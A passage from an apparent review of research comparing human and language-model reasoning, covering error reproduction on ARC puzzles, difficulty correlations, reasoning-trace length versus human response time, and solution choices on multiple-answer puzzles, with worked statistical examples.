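LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) used such a task, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*. Each ARC puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of colored grids. In each pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, filling in the answer cell by cell.

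In one puzzle, the rule is to color the least common shape red and all the others blue. Many people instead colored the rightmost shape red. This is a reasonable guess because the least common shape is also the rightmost in the first two of the three examples, but the third example rules it out.

LeGris and colleagues wanted to recover such mistaken rules automatically. Their method starts from a short program that solves the puzzle correctly, written in a small programming language made for ARC. The language has 160 basic operations, such as rotating a grid or selecting the most common object. The method then works through these steps for each wrong answer:

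1. A language model receives the puzzle, the correct program, a description of the programming language and the wrong answer.
2. It proposes changes to a few lines of the program that might make it produce that wrong answer. It makes five proposals with a limit of two changed lines, five with a limit of four and five with a limit of eight.
3. Ordinary software applies each proposal, discards any that break the language's rules and deletes lines that no longer affect the result.
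4. The software runs each new program on the test grid and keeps it only if the output reproduces the wrong answer. In grids of ten or more cells, it allows up to two cells to differ.

For the puzzle above, replacing "least common" with "rightmost" in the program is enough to reproduce the person's wrong grid. The language model only suggests candidate programs, and they are kept only if running them produces that grid. A persuasive but false explanation of the mistake is therefore rejected unless it also produces the same grid.

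The human answers came from H-ARC, a dataset in which more than 1,700 people attempted the 800 public puzzles of the corpus's first version. Participants had up to three attempts at each puzzle and learned after each attempt whether they were right. LeGris and colleagues removed blank grids and copies of grids in the puzzle. For all but the smallest grids, they also removed answers that were wrong in at most two cells, which were probably misplaced clicks. This left 6,261 unique wrong answers from 1,387 people. The filter removes many slips of performance and keeps mistakes about the rule, which are errors of competence.

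The method reproduced 49% of the remaining wrong attempts. On half of the puzzles, LeGris and colleagues also ran an exhaustive search of more than 16 million single-line changes. This search reproduced 26%, about half as many as the main method on the same puzzles. Many human mistakes are therefore a few steps, rather than one, from the correct rule.

The other half of the attempts are harder to interpret, because they may need more changes than the limits allowed or may not follow any coherent rule. The method also replaces lines but never adds them, so it will tend to miss people who invented a rule more complicated than the real one.

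### Simpler rules and partial fits

Programs that reproduced people's mistakes were shorter than the correct programs, by 19% on average for puzzles with human-written correct programs. Some of this shortening comes from the method, which can delete lines but not add them. To measure that part, LeGris and colleagues ran the same procedure with the correct answer in place of a wrong one, and the programs still became 5% shorter. The remaining gap of about 14 percentage points suggests that people do tend to oversimplify. The shortening was also greater for longer correct programs, as one would expect if people settle for an easier rule when the true one is harder to find.

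Among the mistakes the method reproduced, 21% came from rules that worked on some of the examples but not all. Another 1.7% came from rules that worked on every example but gave an answer marked wrong, which makes them arguably as valid as the official rule. Rules that worked on only some examples were more likely to work on the first ones shown than on the last. People may test a rule on the examples in order and stop once it seems good enough, which psychologists call satisficing. LeGris and colleagues point out another possibility, that puzzle designers put the simpler examples first.

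The most common mistake, at 45%, was basing a choice on the wrong feature, as in the puzzle with the rightmost shape. Another 12% of mistakes left out part of the rule, such as repeating a pattern four times without rotating it. The classification is less certain than the reproduction of answers, because a language model assigned the types. In a test on 148 errors of known type, the full procedure named the right type about three quarters of the time at best, mainly because different programs can produce the same grid. For example, if a center cell keeps its old color, the person may have left it alone deliberately or forgotten to fill it in.

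### Comparing people with reasoning models

LeGris and colleagues then gave 400 of the puzzles to two models that write a reasoning trace before answering, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. They ran GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it writes before it answers. People solve about 60% of these puzzles on a single attempt. The last two columns come from the 56 puzzles on which people and every version of the models made at least one error that the method could reproduce.

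| Model and effort | Accuracy | Wrong answers reproduced | Extra shortening of programs | Mistakes based on the wrong feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, low | 25% | 63% | 29% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium | 51% | 59% | 23% | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high | 72% | 54% | 19% | 62% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 51% | 12% | 64% |

The models made the same broad kinds of mistake as people. They oversimplified and adopted rules that fit only some of the examples, and their most common mistake was using the wrong feature. When one model was set to use more effort, its mistaken rules became less simple and more likely to fit part of the evidence. This is fairly strong evidence that effort itself matters, because the model and the puzzles were the same at all three effort settings. The evidence for a broader relationship between accuracy and simplicity is weaker, because it rests on five points,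 one for people and four for models, and three of those four are the same model at different settings.

The models' errors also differed consistently from people's. Models more often added arithmetic to their mistaken rules, such as doubling a number or increasing it by one. They did this in 10–16% of their errors, depending on the model and setting, compared with about 5% for people. People more often skipped a single step of drawing or coloring, in about 12% of their errors compared with 2–9% for the models. Of the four versions, only GPT-OSS-120B at high effort shared people's tendency to find rules that fit the first examples better than the last.

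To measure how well these differences together distinguish people's errors from models' errors, LeGris and colleagues trained classifiers using only the changes to the programs. Given one human error and one model error on the same puzzle, the classifiers identified the model's error 65–69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This rose to 68–77% for GPT-OSS-120B at low and medium effort. For Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, which are both more accurate than people, the classifiers were right 57–63% of the time and did not reliably beat chance.

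The classifiers behind these figures may have picked up some differences between two Gemini models. Gemini 3 Pro proposed the program changes for the human errors on these puzzles, but it was no longer available when the models' errors were ready, so Gemini 3.5 Flash proposed the changes for those. The switch between Gemini models can't explain why the low-effort errors were easier to identify than the high-effort ones, since Gemini 3.5 Flash handled both. However, the more accurate versions also made fewer errors, so the classifiers had less to learn from and their results are less certain.

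If the pattern holds, a more capable model can make errors that look more like people's, which would be surprising if strong training pushes models towards alien methods. But effort is a setting that a user chooses for a finished model, and both models had already been through post-training. The study has no base models or intermediate checkpoints, so it doesn't measure drift during training. Its result still matters for measuring drift, because reward training can make reasoning traces much longer, as it did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and a later checkpoint might make different errors simply because it reasons for longer. Comparing checkpoints at several fixed trace lengths would help to separate this effect from other effects of training.

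A model can make the same kinds of mistakes as people but make them on different puzzles. Across the 400 puzzles, the rank correlation between people's success rates and those of each of the four model versions was only 0.30 to 0.34. The correlations between the versions were higher, at 0.49 to 0.82, though three of the four are versions of the same model.

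## Do models find hard what people find hard?

The correlation between people's and models' success rates on the ARC puzzles was a difficulty correlation. Unlike error consistency, a difficulty correlation can still work when a model almost never fails, as long as the model takes longer on some problems than on others.

### Estimating difficulty

The simplest estimate of a problem's difficulty for people is the share who get it wrong. If 12 of 40 people fail a problem, its difficulty is 0.30. This works when everyone attempts every problem but can mislead when different people attempt different ones. For example, if 80% of a strong group solve problem A and 60% of a weaker group solve problem B, B may still be the easier problem.

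Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, deals with this by estimating people's abilities and the items' difficulties together. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, a person of ability θ solves an item of difficulty b with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

Ability (θ) and difficulty (b) share one scale, and the probability of success is 1/2 when they are equal. If everyone in the strong group, which attempted A, has an ability of 2 and everyone in the weaker group, which attempted B, has −0.5, then A's difficulty is about 0.6 and B's is about −0.9, so B is easier despite its lower success rate. To put both groups on one scale, researchers need some items that both groups attempted. Fuller versions multiply θ − b by a number for each item that describes how sharply success rises with ability.

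The Rasch model assumes that items have the same order of difficulty for everyone. A language model that fails easy items and solves hard ones breaks this assumption, and a study of drift is meant to detect that pattern. It is therefore safer to estimate human difficulty from people's answers alone and add the language model afterward.

Response time is another estimate of difficulty, useful when nearly everyone succeeds. Researchers usually take logarithms or medians so that a few very slow responses don't dominate. Response time can still mislead, because long items take longer to read and people who give up may answer quickly.

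Researchers can measure how hard an item is for a model by sampling many answers to it and taking the share that are wrong. If 30 of 50 answers are right, the difficulty is 0.40, with a standard error of about 0.07. A single answer gives only 0 or 1, which is very noisy. Some studies instead use the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. For models that write a reasoning trace, the number of tokens in the trace is the usual counterpart to human response time.

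Many studies then compare ranks. Spearman's correlation ranks the n items for each side and, if there are no ties, equals

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Kendall's correlation considers every pair of items. If people and the model agree about which item is harder in 70% of pairs and disagree in 30%, it is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. One version allows for ties, which are common when only a few people answered each item.

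### Failures on easy items

The best-known result on this question is from *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, Nature, 2024), which compared models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition and anagrams. Items that were easier for people were generally easier for the models too. But even the larger models with more post-training had no range of easy items that they always got right. They also gave plausible wrong answers to many questions that earlier models had avoided answering.

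The newest model in that study was GPT-4. The finding about avoidance still matters for comparing checkpoints, because a model that stops declining questions will give more wrong answers even if it is as capable as before.

Later work also found some agreement with people, along with odd failures. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) used 58 New York Times Spelling Bee puzzles, in which the solver lists words made from seven letters, always including one required letter. Each puzzle had success rates from 10,000 human solvers, some of whom may have used the site's hints. Tuck and Verma ran Qwen3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini in 39 configurations and scored a word's difficulty by how many configurations missed it. The rank correlations with human difficulty were between 0.28 and 0.42. But 94–98% of the configurations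 missed "data", "loll" and "acai", which 83–91% of people found.

Tuck and Verma suspect that the models avoid valid words with unusual spellings. However, the best Qwen3 configuration listed only about 13 valid words per puzzle, while the average puzzle has 47, so it may have missed some words because it stopped early rather than because they were hard.

On other easy problems, recent models rarely fail. In the multiple-solution puzzle study by Wang and colleagues, people solved 90.5% of the main puzzles with up to four tries at each, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave valid answers at least 98% of the time with one try. The 2024 result therefore isn't necessarily a fixed property of larger or more heavily trained models.

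### Misleading sentences

Garden-path sentences mislead readers in a predictable way. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the man seems to be hunting the deer until the reader reaches "ran" and needs "the deer" as its subject. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, showed people such sentences one word at a time and then asked, for example, whether the man hunted the deer. They counted "no" as correct because the sentence doesn't say what he hunted. Participants were right on only 37% of these questions, including those about less misleading versions of the sentences. They were right on 95% of simple questions, such as whether the deer ran into the woods.

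The researchers tested possible causes of the mistake. They reversed the clauses ("The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted"), replaced the deer with a child (whom the man is unlikely to hunt), or used verbs like "washed" that make sense without an object. People did better after each change, and making the object implausible helped more than reversing the clauses.

Models answered the same questions with the whole sentence in view. Amouyal and colleagues averaged the probability of the correct answer over eight prompts and used Kendall's correlation to compare it with people's accuracy on each item. Larger models ranked the items by difficulty more like people did. Instruction tuning, post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, made little difference.

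They also tested 15 checkpoints of OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, two models whose developers published copies saved throughout pretraining. OLMo-7B's ordering of the items came to resemble people's more closely as pretraining went on. OLMo-1B's did not, possibly because it was too weak to do the task. The OLMo-7B result is valuable because it tracks human-likeness within one training run, using the same items and human sample throughout. Only ten people answered each question, but the resulting noise is the same for every checkpoint, so it can't explain the rise. Some of the rise might be due to OLMo-7B becoming able to answer such questions at all.

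A second study, *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025), covered a wider range of structures. It tested 31 models on four kinds of garden-path sentence and three other difficult structures, including clauses placed inside clauses, as in "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat." People averaged 28% on the difficult sentences. GPT-5 at low reasoning effort scored 94% on the three other structures but 47% on the garden-path sentences. High effort raised its scores on the four garden-path types by 29 to 55 percentage points.

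Across the seven structures, larger models' order of difficulty was closer to people's. The highest Spearman correlation was 0.93, for OpenAI's o4-mini. By the formula above, its order differed from people's by only two swaps of neighboring structures. This is a close match, but with seven structures, one more swap would lower the correlation to 0.89.

Each difficult sentence also had a plainer version, on which people did better. Very weak models did badly on both versions and very strong ones did well on both, so only models in between showed the human pattern of doing better on the plainer version. A single model could pass through the same stages during training. Its resemblance to people would then rise and later fall as its accuracy grew, even if nothing else about how it read the sentences changed.

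### Thinking time and trace length

When a model rarely fails, the length of its reasoning trace still varies. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) compared trace lengths with people's response times in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (PNAS). The first version covered four kinds of reasoning, and the published version covered seven tasks. Hu and Wang (2026) summarize the DeepSeek-R1 results in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*. Trace length and response time had an average correlation of 0.57 within a task, so syllogisms that took people longer, for example, tended to get longer traces. Across tasks, the averages correlated at 0.97. The result is notable because a reward for correct answers does not depend on how long people take.

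Three critical letters followed in the same journal in 2026. Vankov and colleagues changed the reasoning-effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B and found almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. The model also wrote long traces for problems as trivial as 2 + 2. They concluded that trace length may reflect a learned habit of wordiness rather than the effort a problem requires.

Hu, who later wrote the study with Wang, argued that a trace may help the model produce its next words without faithfully representing the computation behind them. Dujmović argued that similar behavior doesn't show a similar mechanism, giving the example of a bird and a car. Their journey times would correlate well, since both take longer to go farther, but they move in quite different ways.

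De Varda and colleagues answered each letter. They defended the correlation as a robust finding about behavior and did not claim that people and models use the same algorithm. They said that a model's trace, like a person's spoken account of their own thinking, need not reveal the underlying computation. They argued that models do write more for harder problems and that trivial ones, such as 2 + 2, are at the bottom of the range. They accepted that more evidence was needed.

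This largely concedes Dujmović's point, but trace length can still be used to measure difficulty. The objection about wordiness is a more serious problem for that measure. If a model writes more whenever a problem looks long or formal, trace length could match people's response times without tracking how much work the problem requires.

### Changing the effort

Hu and Wang tested this in May 2026 with GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high reasoning effort. They used six tasks from de Varda and colleagues' set, including arithmetic, syllogisms and judgments about causes. For each task, they correlated the logarithm of trace length with the logarithm of human response time. The correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 depending on the task and model but barely changed with effort. Across tasks, the correlation was 0.89 at all three effort levels.

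The effort setting, however, had barely changed the traces. On arithmetic, their average length was nearly the same at low and high effort. Hu and Wang acknowledge that an unchanged correlation is uninformative if the traces haven't changed. They interpret the setting as an upper limit on length that easy problems never reach, and think the model learns during training how to divide effort between problems. That explanation is reasonable, but the experiment had little chance of detecting an effect of effort. Their statistical tests were also inconclusive. The Bayes factors were about 0.42, which means the data were about 2.4 times as probable if effort had no effect than if it had one, below the usual threshold of 3 for moderate evidence.

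The choice of tasks probably matters. Hu and Wang left out the ARC puzzles from the original set, arguing that they depend on visual and spatial skills. LeGris and colleagues found that higher effort greatly improved GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on those puzzles. GPT-5's large gains on garden-path sentences also came from higher effort.

Hu and Wang's arithmetic results are better evidence that models don't just write more for longer problems. Problems with three numbers got longer traces than problems with two, but they are also longer. A carry makes a sum harder without making it longer, as in 47 + 38 compared with 41 + 38, so a model that only wrote more for longer problems would show no carry effect. Carries slowed people down when the problems were in digits but had no clear effect when they were in words. GPT-OSS-120B showed a clear carry effect for digits at all three effort levels, while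 the smaller model didn't match the human pattern as well.

If training determines how a model divides its effort among problems, the kind of training should matter. Hu and colleagues studied distillation in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026). In distillation, supervised fine-tuning trains a student model to imitate a teacher's reasoning traces. The correlation between trace length and human response time averaged 0.64 for the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, and 0.34 for its students. The students may therefore copy the style of long reasoning without learning which problems need it.

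Hu and Wang also attribute the humanlike pattern to reinforcement learning. The drop from 0.64 to 0.34 is weak support for this, because it is a difference between a teacher and other models, rather than between one model before and after reward training. Still, it goes against the simple expectation that imitation keeps a model humanlike and reward training makes it less so.

### Removing the effect of length

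Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, used problems whose form doesn't reveal how hard they are. A model could learn that certain forms of syllogism are difficult and write more whenever it meets one. In abductive reasoning, the task is to find the best explanation for incomplete evidence. One item says that Alec works at a renaissance fair and that "they" had to make something seem like part of the act. Did Alec jump up in front of everyone, or did his phone ring during a performance? (The expected answer is the phone.)

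The study had 160 items, and each of its 120 participants answered 40. Longer items took people longer, with a correlation of 0.67 between item length and response time. Arthur therefore reported partial correlations, which measure the association that remains after removing what length predicts about each side. With x for response time, y for trace length and z for item length, the partial correlation is

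(r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

Suppose trace length correlated at 0.50 with both response time and item length. Given this study's correlation of 0.67 between response time and item length, the partial correlation between trace length and response time would be about 0.26, so roughly half of the apparent agreement would have come from item length. Hu and Wang's correlations don't control for item length.

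After the control, trace length still correlated with response time in all seven reasoning models, from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-120B. The highest correlation accounts for about 35% of the variation that the noise ceiling allows. This is good evidence that trace length reflects more than problem length, although much of the variation in human difficulty remains unexplained.

The correlation was 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1, which its developers built on V3 using reinforcement learning. This pair is the closest the study comes to a before-and-after comparison, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.22). The measures also differed slightly, because Arthur counted V3's whole response but only R1's trace.

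The number of samples also affected the results. GPT-OSS-20B's correlation was 0.41 with one answer per item and about 0.55 with the average of 25 answers. Arthur drew those 25 at a higher temperature, which makes a model's choices more random. At a still higher temperature, the correlation fell below 0.25. A study that changed the number of samples or the temperature between checkpoints could therefore show a false drift or hide a real one. When Arthur changed GPT-OSS-20B's effort setting instead, the correlation was 0.34 at low effort and 0.30 at high, a difference that chance could easily explain. High effort did raise accuracy from 54% to 69% on the third of items that people found hardest, so the setting clearly affected the model's work.

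People and models also failed on similar items. Participants were right 82.5% of the time on items that DeepSeek-R1 got right and 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong. With two options, 47.8% is slightly below chance, which suggests that some of the official answers are debatable. People and models may both have preferred the other explanation on those items, so some of the shared difficulty may not come from harder reasoning.

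Trace length and response time can also diverge on the same item. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) found that people spend less time on an item when they get it wrong than when they get it right, while reasoning models write more. Both still take longer on harder items overall. This difference affects comparisons between checkpoints, because a model that becomes more accurate will have fewer long, failed traces in its averages. Using only correct answers avoids the problem, but leaves fewer traces for the hardest items.

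### When tasks are pooled

Wang and colleagues, who also found that models chose different solutions from people, measured difficulty on 20 puzzles in each of five families. They used people's median response time and each model's median number of reasoning tokens, counting only correct answers. Within a family, people and models largely agreed about which puzzles were harder. The average correlation was 0.59 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.62 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.72 for Claude Opus 4.8. When the researchers pooled all 100 puzzles, the correlations were negative, between −0.51 and −0.32.

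A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose there are three arithmetic puzzles and three mazes, ranked from 1 for the quickest to 6 for the slowest:

| Puzzle | People's rank | Model's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic A | 4 | 1 |
| Arithmetic B | 5 | 2 |
| Arithmetic C | 6 | 3 |
| Maze A | 1 | 4 |
| Maze B | 2 | 5 |
| Maze C | 3 | 6 |

Within each family, the puzzles have the same difficulty order for people and the model, so both correlations are 1. Across all six puzzles, every rank differs by 3, so Σd² is 54 and Spearman's correlation is 1 − 324/210, or about −0.54. The overall correlation is negative because people take longer on every arithmetic puzzle than on any maze, while the order of the two families is reversed for the model.

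The real data had the same structure. Arithmetic puzzles, in which the solver had to make 24 from four numbers, were on average the slowest family for people and the quickest for every model. Mazes were the slowest for the models and quicker than average for people. The models received the puzzles as images, and may have been slow on mazes because they had to work out in words a layout that people can see at a glance.

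Both correlations are valid, but the within-family one measures whether the same features make a puzzle harder than others of its kind, while the pooled one also reflects which kinds of puzzle are hard. The within-family averages also hide some variation. Correlations with people were between 0.77 and 0.86 for placing rooks on a board, but only 0.17 for GPT on Sudoku (95% interval −0.32 to 0.58).

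The 0.97 across tasks in the PNAS study is also a comparison between kinds of problem. MIT News reported that the problems needing the most processing from reasoning models are "the very same problems" that people take time over. That may be true of the study's seven tasks, but a different choice of tasks can reverse it. Arithmetic was the quickest task for both people and models in Hu and Wang's version, while the arithmetic puzzle of making 24 was the slowest for people in the puzzle study.

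Training could produce the same reversal. Suppose an early checkpoint ranked the six puzzles exactly as people do, and reward training on mathematics then made the model faster at all the arithmetic puzzles. The pooled correlation would fall from 1 to −0.54 while the correlation within each family stayed at 1, so the model would look less humanlike only on the pooled measure. To detect this, researchers need to report the correlation within each family at every checkpoint, along with each family's average difficulty for people and for the model.

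## Do models reach right answers by the routes people take?

A person and a model can find the same sums hard and still do them differently. Researchers can compare their methods directly by looking at how each reached the answer to problems that both solve.

The usual tool is strategy classification, which sorts solutions by method and ignores whether the answer is right. For two-digit addition it would go roughly like this:

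1. Researchers collect protocols, which are records of people thinking aloud or writing out their working, and list the methods they find. For 47 + 38, the list might be adding in columns, rounding, splitting (40 + 30, then 7 + 8) and "other".
2. They write a rule for applying each label, including what to do when someone changes method halfway.
3. At least two coders label the solutions independently, ideally without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them.
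4. The researchers measure how well the coders agree and revise the rules if agreement is poor.
5. They compare how often people and the model use each method, problem by problem.

Researchers usually report coder agreement as Cohen's kappa, the statistic also used to measure error consistency. Suppose two coders agree on 85% of solutions. If each coder labels half the solutions "columns" and half "rounding", chance would give 50% agreement and kappa is 0.70. If each labels 80% of the solutions "columns", chance would give 68% agreement and kappa is 0.53. Kappa can therefore fall between two checkpoints just because training has made one method dominant.

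Coders using a list of methods drawn from human protocols would have to label any method that no person uses as "other". A growing share of "other" during reward training would therefore be a sign that the model was moving away from human methods, provided the coders could follow its solutions.

Researchers can label thousands of solutions with a language model, but it may make the same mistake every time, whereas tired human coders err more or less at random. Model-written solutions may also be easier for it to label, because they spell out steps that people skip. Two runs of the same labeller can agree perfectly and both be wrong. Researchers therefore need to check the labels against human coders' labels, separately for solutions written by people and by the model being studied, and use the same labeller at every checkpoint.

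### Puzzles with several right answers

Wang and colleagues avoided labelling in their study of multiple-solution puzzles, because there each valid solution is its own category. The puzzles came in five families:

- **Arithmetic:** make 24 from four numbers.
- **Maze:** find a shortest path.
- **Rooks:** place tokens so that no two share a row or column.
- **Minesweeper:** name a hidden cell that the clues force to be safe, or force to be a mine.
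- **Sudoku:** name an empty cell where a given digit can legally go.

Of the 521 participants, 104 attempted all 100 main puzzles, and the other 417 did puzzles presented in varying ways. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered each puzzle 100 times. The comparison used only correct answers.

Suppose a maze has four shortest paths, and people and a model choose them this often:

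| | Path A | Path B | Path C | Path D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Model | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Total variation distance measures how far apart the two distributions are. With p_j and q_j for the shares choosing solution j, it is

d(p, q) = ½ Σ_j |p_j − q_j|.

The distance here is ½ (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.50, so half of the model's answers would have to move to other paths to match people's. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no paths in common.

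Normalized entropy measures how evenly one solver's answers are spread over the k valid solutions:

H = −Σ_j p_j log₂ p_j / log₂ k.

Normalized entropy is 0 if the solver always gives the same solution and 1 if all solutions are equally common. In the example it is about 0.92 for people and 0.23 for the model. Entropy does not depend on which solutions are popular, so a model that chose path D 90% of the time and path C 10% would also score 0.23.

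In the real data, the gap in average entropy between people and models was widest for rooks, Minesweeper and Sudoku:

| Family | People | GPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Maze | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Rooks | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Minesweeper | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Sudoku | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Mean | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

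The models' choices of solution were generally closer to one another's than to people's. The average distance between people and a model was 0.45 for Claude, 0.46 for Gemini and 0.54 for GPT, compared with 0.32 to 0.38 between two models. Sampling noise explains little of this, since two random groups of 94 people choosing among five equally popular solutions would differ by only about 0.12. People and each model shared a most popular solution on 43% of puzzles, and pairs of models did so on 54–68%. Arithmetic was an exception, with the models' choices about as far from one another's as from people's.

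These differences are large, but they show less about method than they seem to. People's answers were only 0.30 from a uniform distribution, so a program that listed every valid solution and picked one at random would have matched them more closely than any of the three models did, even though probably none of the participants worked that way.

Pooled answers also hide how consistent each person is, as in the triad task. The human distribution comes from about a hundred people who each answered once, while each model's comes from asking the same model 100 times. The results therefore show that answers vary more from person to person than from run to run of one model, but they don't show that one person asked repeatedly would vary more than a model.

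### Changing the presentation

Wang and colleagues also changed how puzzles looked without changing which solutions were valid. In one test, they flipped Sudoku and Minesweeper boards left to right, top to bottom or both. A solver guided only by the clues would choose the same cell in its new position. In another test, they outlined some of the valid cells and an equal number of invalid ones. The models' choices shifted a lot in both tests. People's choices shifted somewhat with the outlines, but less than the models'.

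The effect of flipping may come from a habit of favoring certain positions, such as the first valid cell in reading order. Claude showed such a habit in the potion game, where it mostly chose the first item on the list.

The previous puzzle influenced people's answers more than the models'. When one puzzle was a rotated or reflected version of the one before it, people's answers to the two were more closely related than the models'. However, people solved the puzzles one after the other, while the models saw both in a single image, so the difference may partly come from the procedure.

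Asking the models to act as human participants, or raising their reasoning effort from low to medium, made little difference. Each change moved a model's average distance from people by less than 0.02. The effects were larger within some families. For example, with the ordinary prompt, medium effort moved Claude 0.08 farther from people on Sudoku. The study did not test high effort, which changed models' results considerably on other tasks.

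All three models were already fully trained, so the study can't show when in training their answers became so concentrated. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced the diversity of outputs compared with supervised fine-tuning. A similar effect could explain the concentration here, because a reward for correctness is the same for every valid solution and so doesn't encourage a model to keep using several. Running the same puzzles on a base model and its later checkpoints would test this idea.

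### From the answer back to the method

The solution a solver chooses can still give clues about the method used. For example, a solver can make 24 from 1, 2, 3 and 5 with (1 + 2) × (3 + 5) or (1 + 2 + 5) × 3. The first combines two pairs and uses the numbers in the order shown, and the second does neither. Wang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to find which features of a solution made each solver more likely to choose it.

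On the arithmetic puzzles, people and all three models favored expressions that combined two pairs. Only people clearly avoided division and kept to the displayed order, while Gemini leaned towards rearranging the numbers. In mazes, people and all three models preferred paths with fewer turns. On the rook puzzles, the models favored cells that appear in many of the valid placements, but people showed no such preference.

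The researchers then tested whether these features could predict choices on a puzzle left out of the fitting. For people's arithmetic, the predictions covered 79% of the distance from random guessing to the best possible score. For Sudoku, they were not reliably better than guessing for people or for any model. GPT nearly always chose the same cell in a given Sudoku, yet the features couldn't predict which one.

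Even a good prediction of an answer doesn't show how the solver reached it. Someone who writes (1 + 2) × (3 + 5) may have added the pairs and noticed that 3 × 8 is 24, or may have started from 3 × 8 and looked for a way to make each factor. Two solvers might also search in the same way, find the same valid solutions and differ only in which one they report.

### Written solutions to mathematics problems

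Full written solutions contain more of the method. *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written and model-generated solutions to 4,895 mathematics problems, mostly from competitions. A language model extracted three to five strategies from each solution, and fixed rules then matched these to a list of 30. The list came from problem-solving guidebooks and included splitting into cases, following angles around a figure and setting up coordinates. Each problem counted equally in the totals, however many strategies its solutions contained.

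People's solutions made more use of symmetry, extra lines or points, and quantities that stay fixed as a problem changes, while the models' solutions relied more on algebra, equations and coordinates. The difference was moderate overall but much larger in geometry. In algebra and number theory, people and models used similar strategies.

The contrast shows up in proofs that the line joining the midpoints of two sides of a triangle is parallel to the third side. One way to prove this is to notice that the line cuts off a half-size copy of the triangle, so the corresponding sides are parallel. Another is to place the corners at (0, 0), (2a, 0) and (2b, 2c). The midpoints of the two upper sides are then (b, c) and (a + b, c), which are at the same height, so the line between them is parallel to the base. The second proof takes less insight into the figure and more calculation.

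Experts write competition solutions for readers, so the solutions leave out false starts and may present a neater route than the one that led to the answer. The difference in geometry seems too large to come only from this, but the comparison is with published experts, not people in general.

Liang and colleagues also tested the strategies as hints for two small reasoning models. The most common strategies in solutions were not always the most helpful. Hints to use similar or congruent triangles helped more when they came from human solutions, even though models used that strategy less often themselves. A model may therefore be able to use a human strategy that it rarely uses unprompted, and counting the strategies it usually uses would not show this.

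### Right answers from unintended rules

Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute has studied whether models solve abstract puzzles by the rules the designers intended. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 480 puzzles from ConceptARC, which are simpler than the ARC puzzles and organized around concepts such as "inside and outside". They asked each model for the output grid and the rule behind it, then compared the models' rules with rules that people had written in an earlier study.

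The researchers sorted the rules into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted all the examples in another way, and those that did not fit the examples. One puzzle asks for the color in the middle of a row. The models received colors as numbers, and Claude's rule was to find the numbers that occur least often, put them in order and take the second smallest. This rule fits the examples and happened to give the right answer, but it ignores where the colors are in the row.

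When the models received the grids as text and could run code, o3 solved 76% of the puzzles and people solved 73%. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, as did about 27% of Gemini's and about 19% of Claude's, compared with about 7% of people's. On a sample of 192 rules, four coders agreed 85% of the time on average, with a mean kappa of 0.70.

The coders couldn't classify another 19% of the rules that accompanied people's correct answers, mostly because the rules were missing or unclear. If all of these were unintended, people's share of unintended rules would be 26%, about the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be smaller than reported.

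The input format may also explain some of the difference between people and models. People saw colored pictures, while the models received digits, which can suggest rules about size and order. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that no one has tested whether people given digits would take the same shortcuts. When the models received pictures, o3 solved only 29% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule on 40%, so it often found the human idea without applying it correctly.

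A model's rule also varied between runs. Across three runs on 48 puzzles, the rule was classified the same way every time in only about 55% of cases. One solution per puzzle is therefore not enough to tell whether a model's methods changed between two checkpoints.

### Reward and the choice among known methods

These comparisons all used finished models. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) instead tracked a model's problem-solving methods during training, in a small, controlled experiment. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to do arithmetic on 11 relabelled numbers, so that it couldn't rely on familiar sums.

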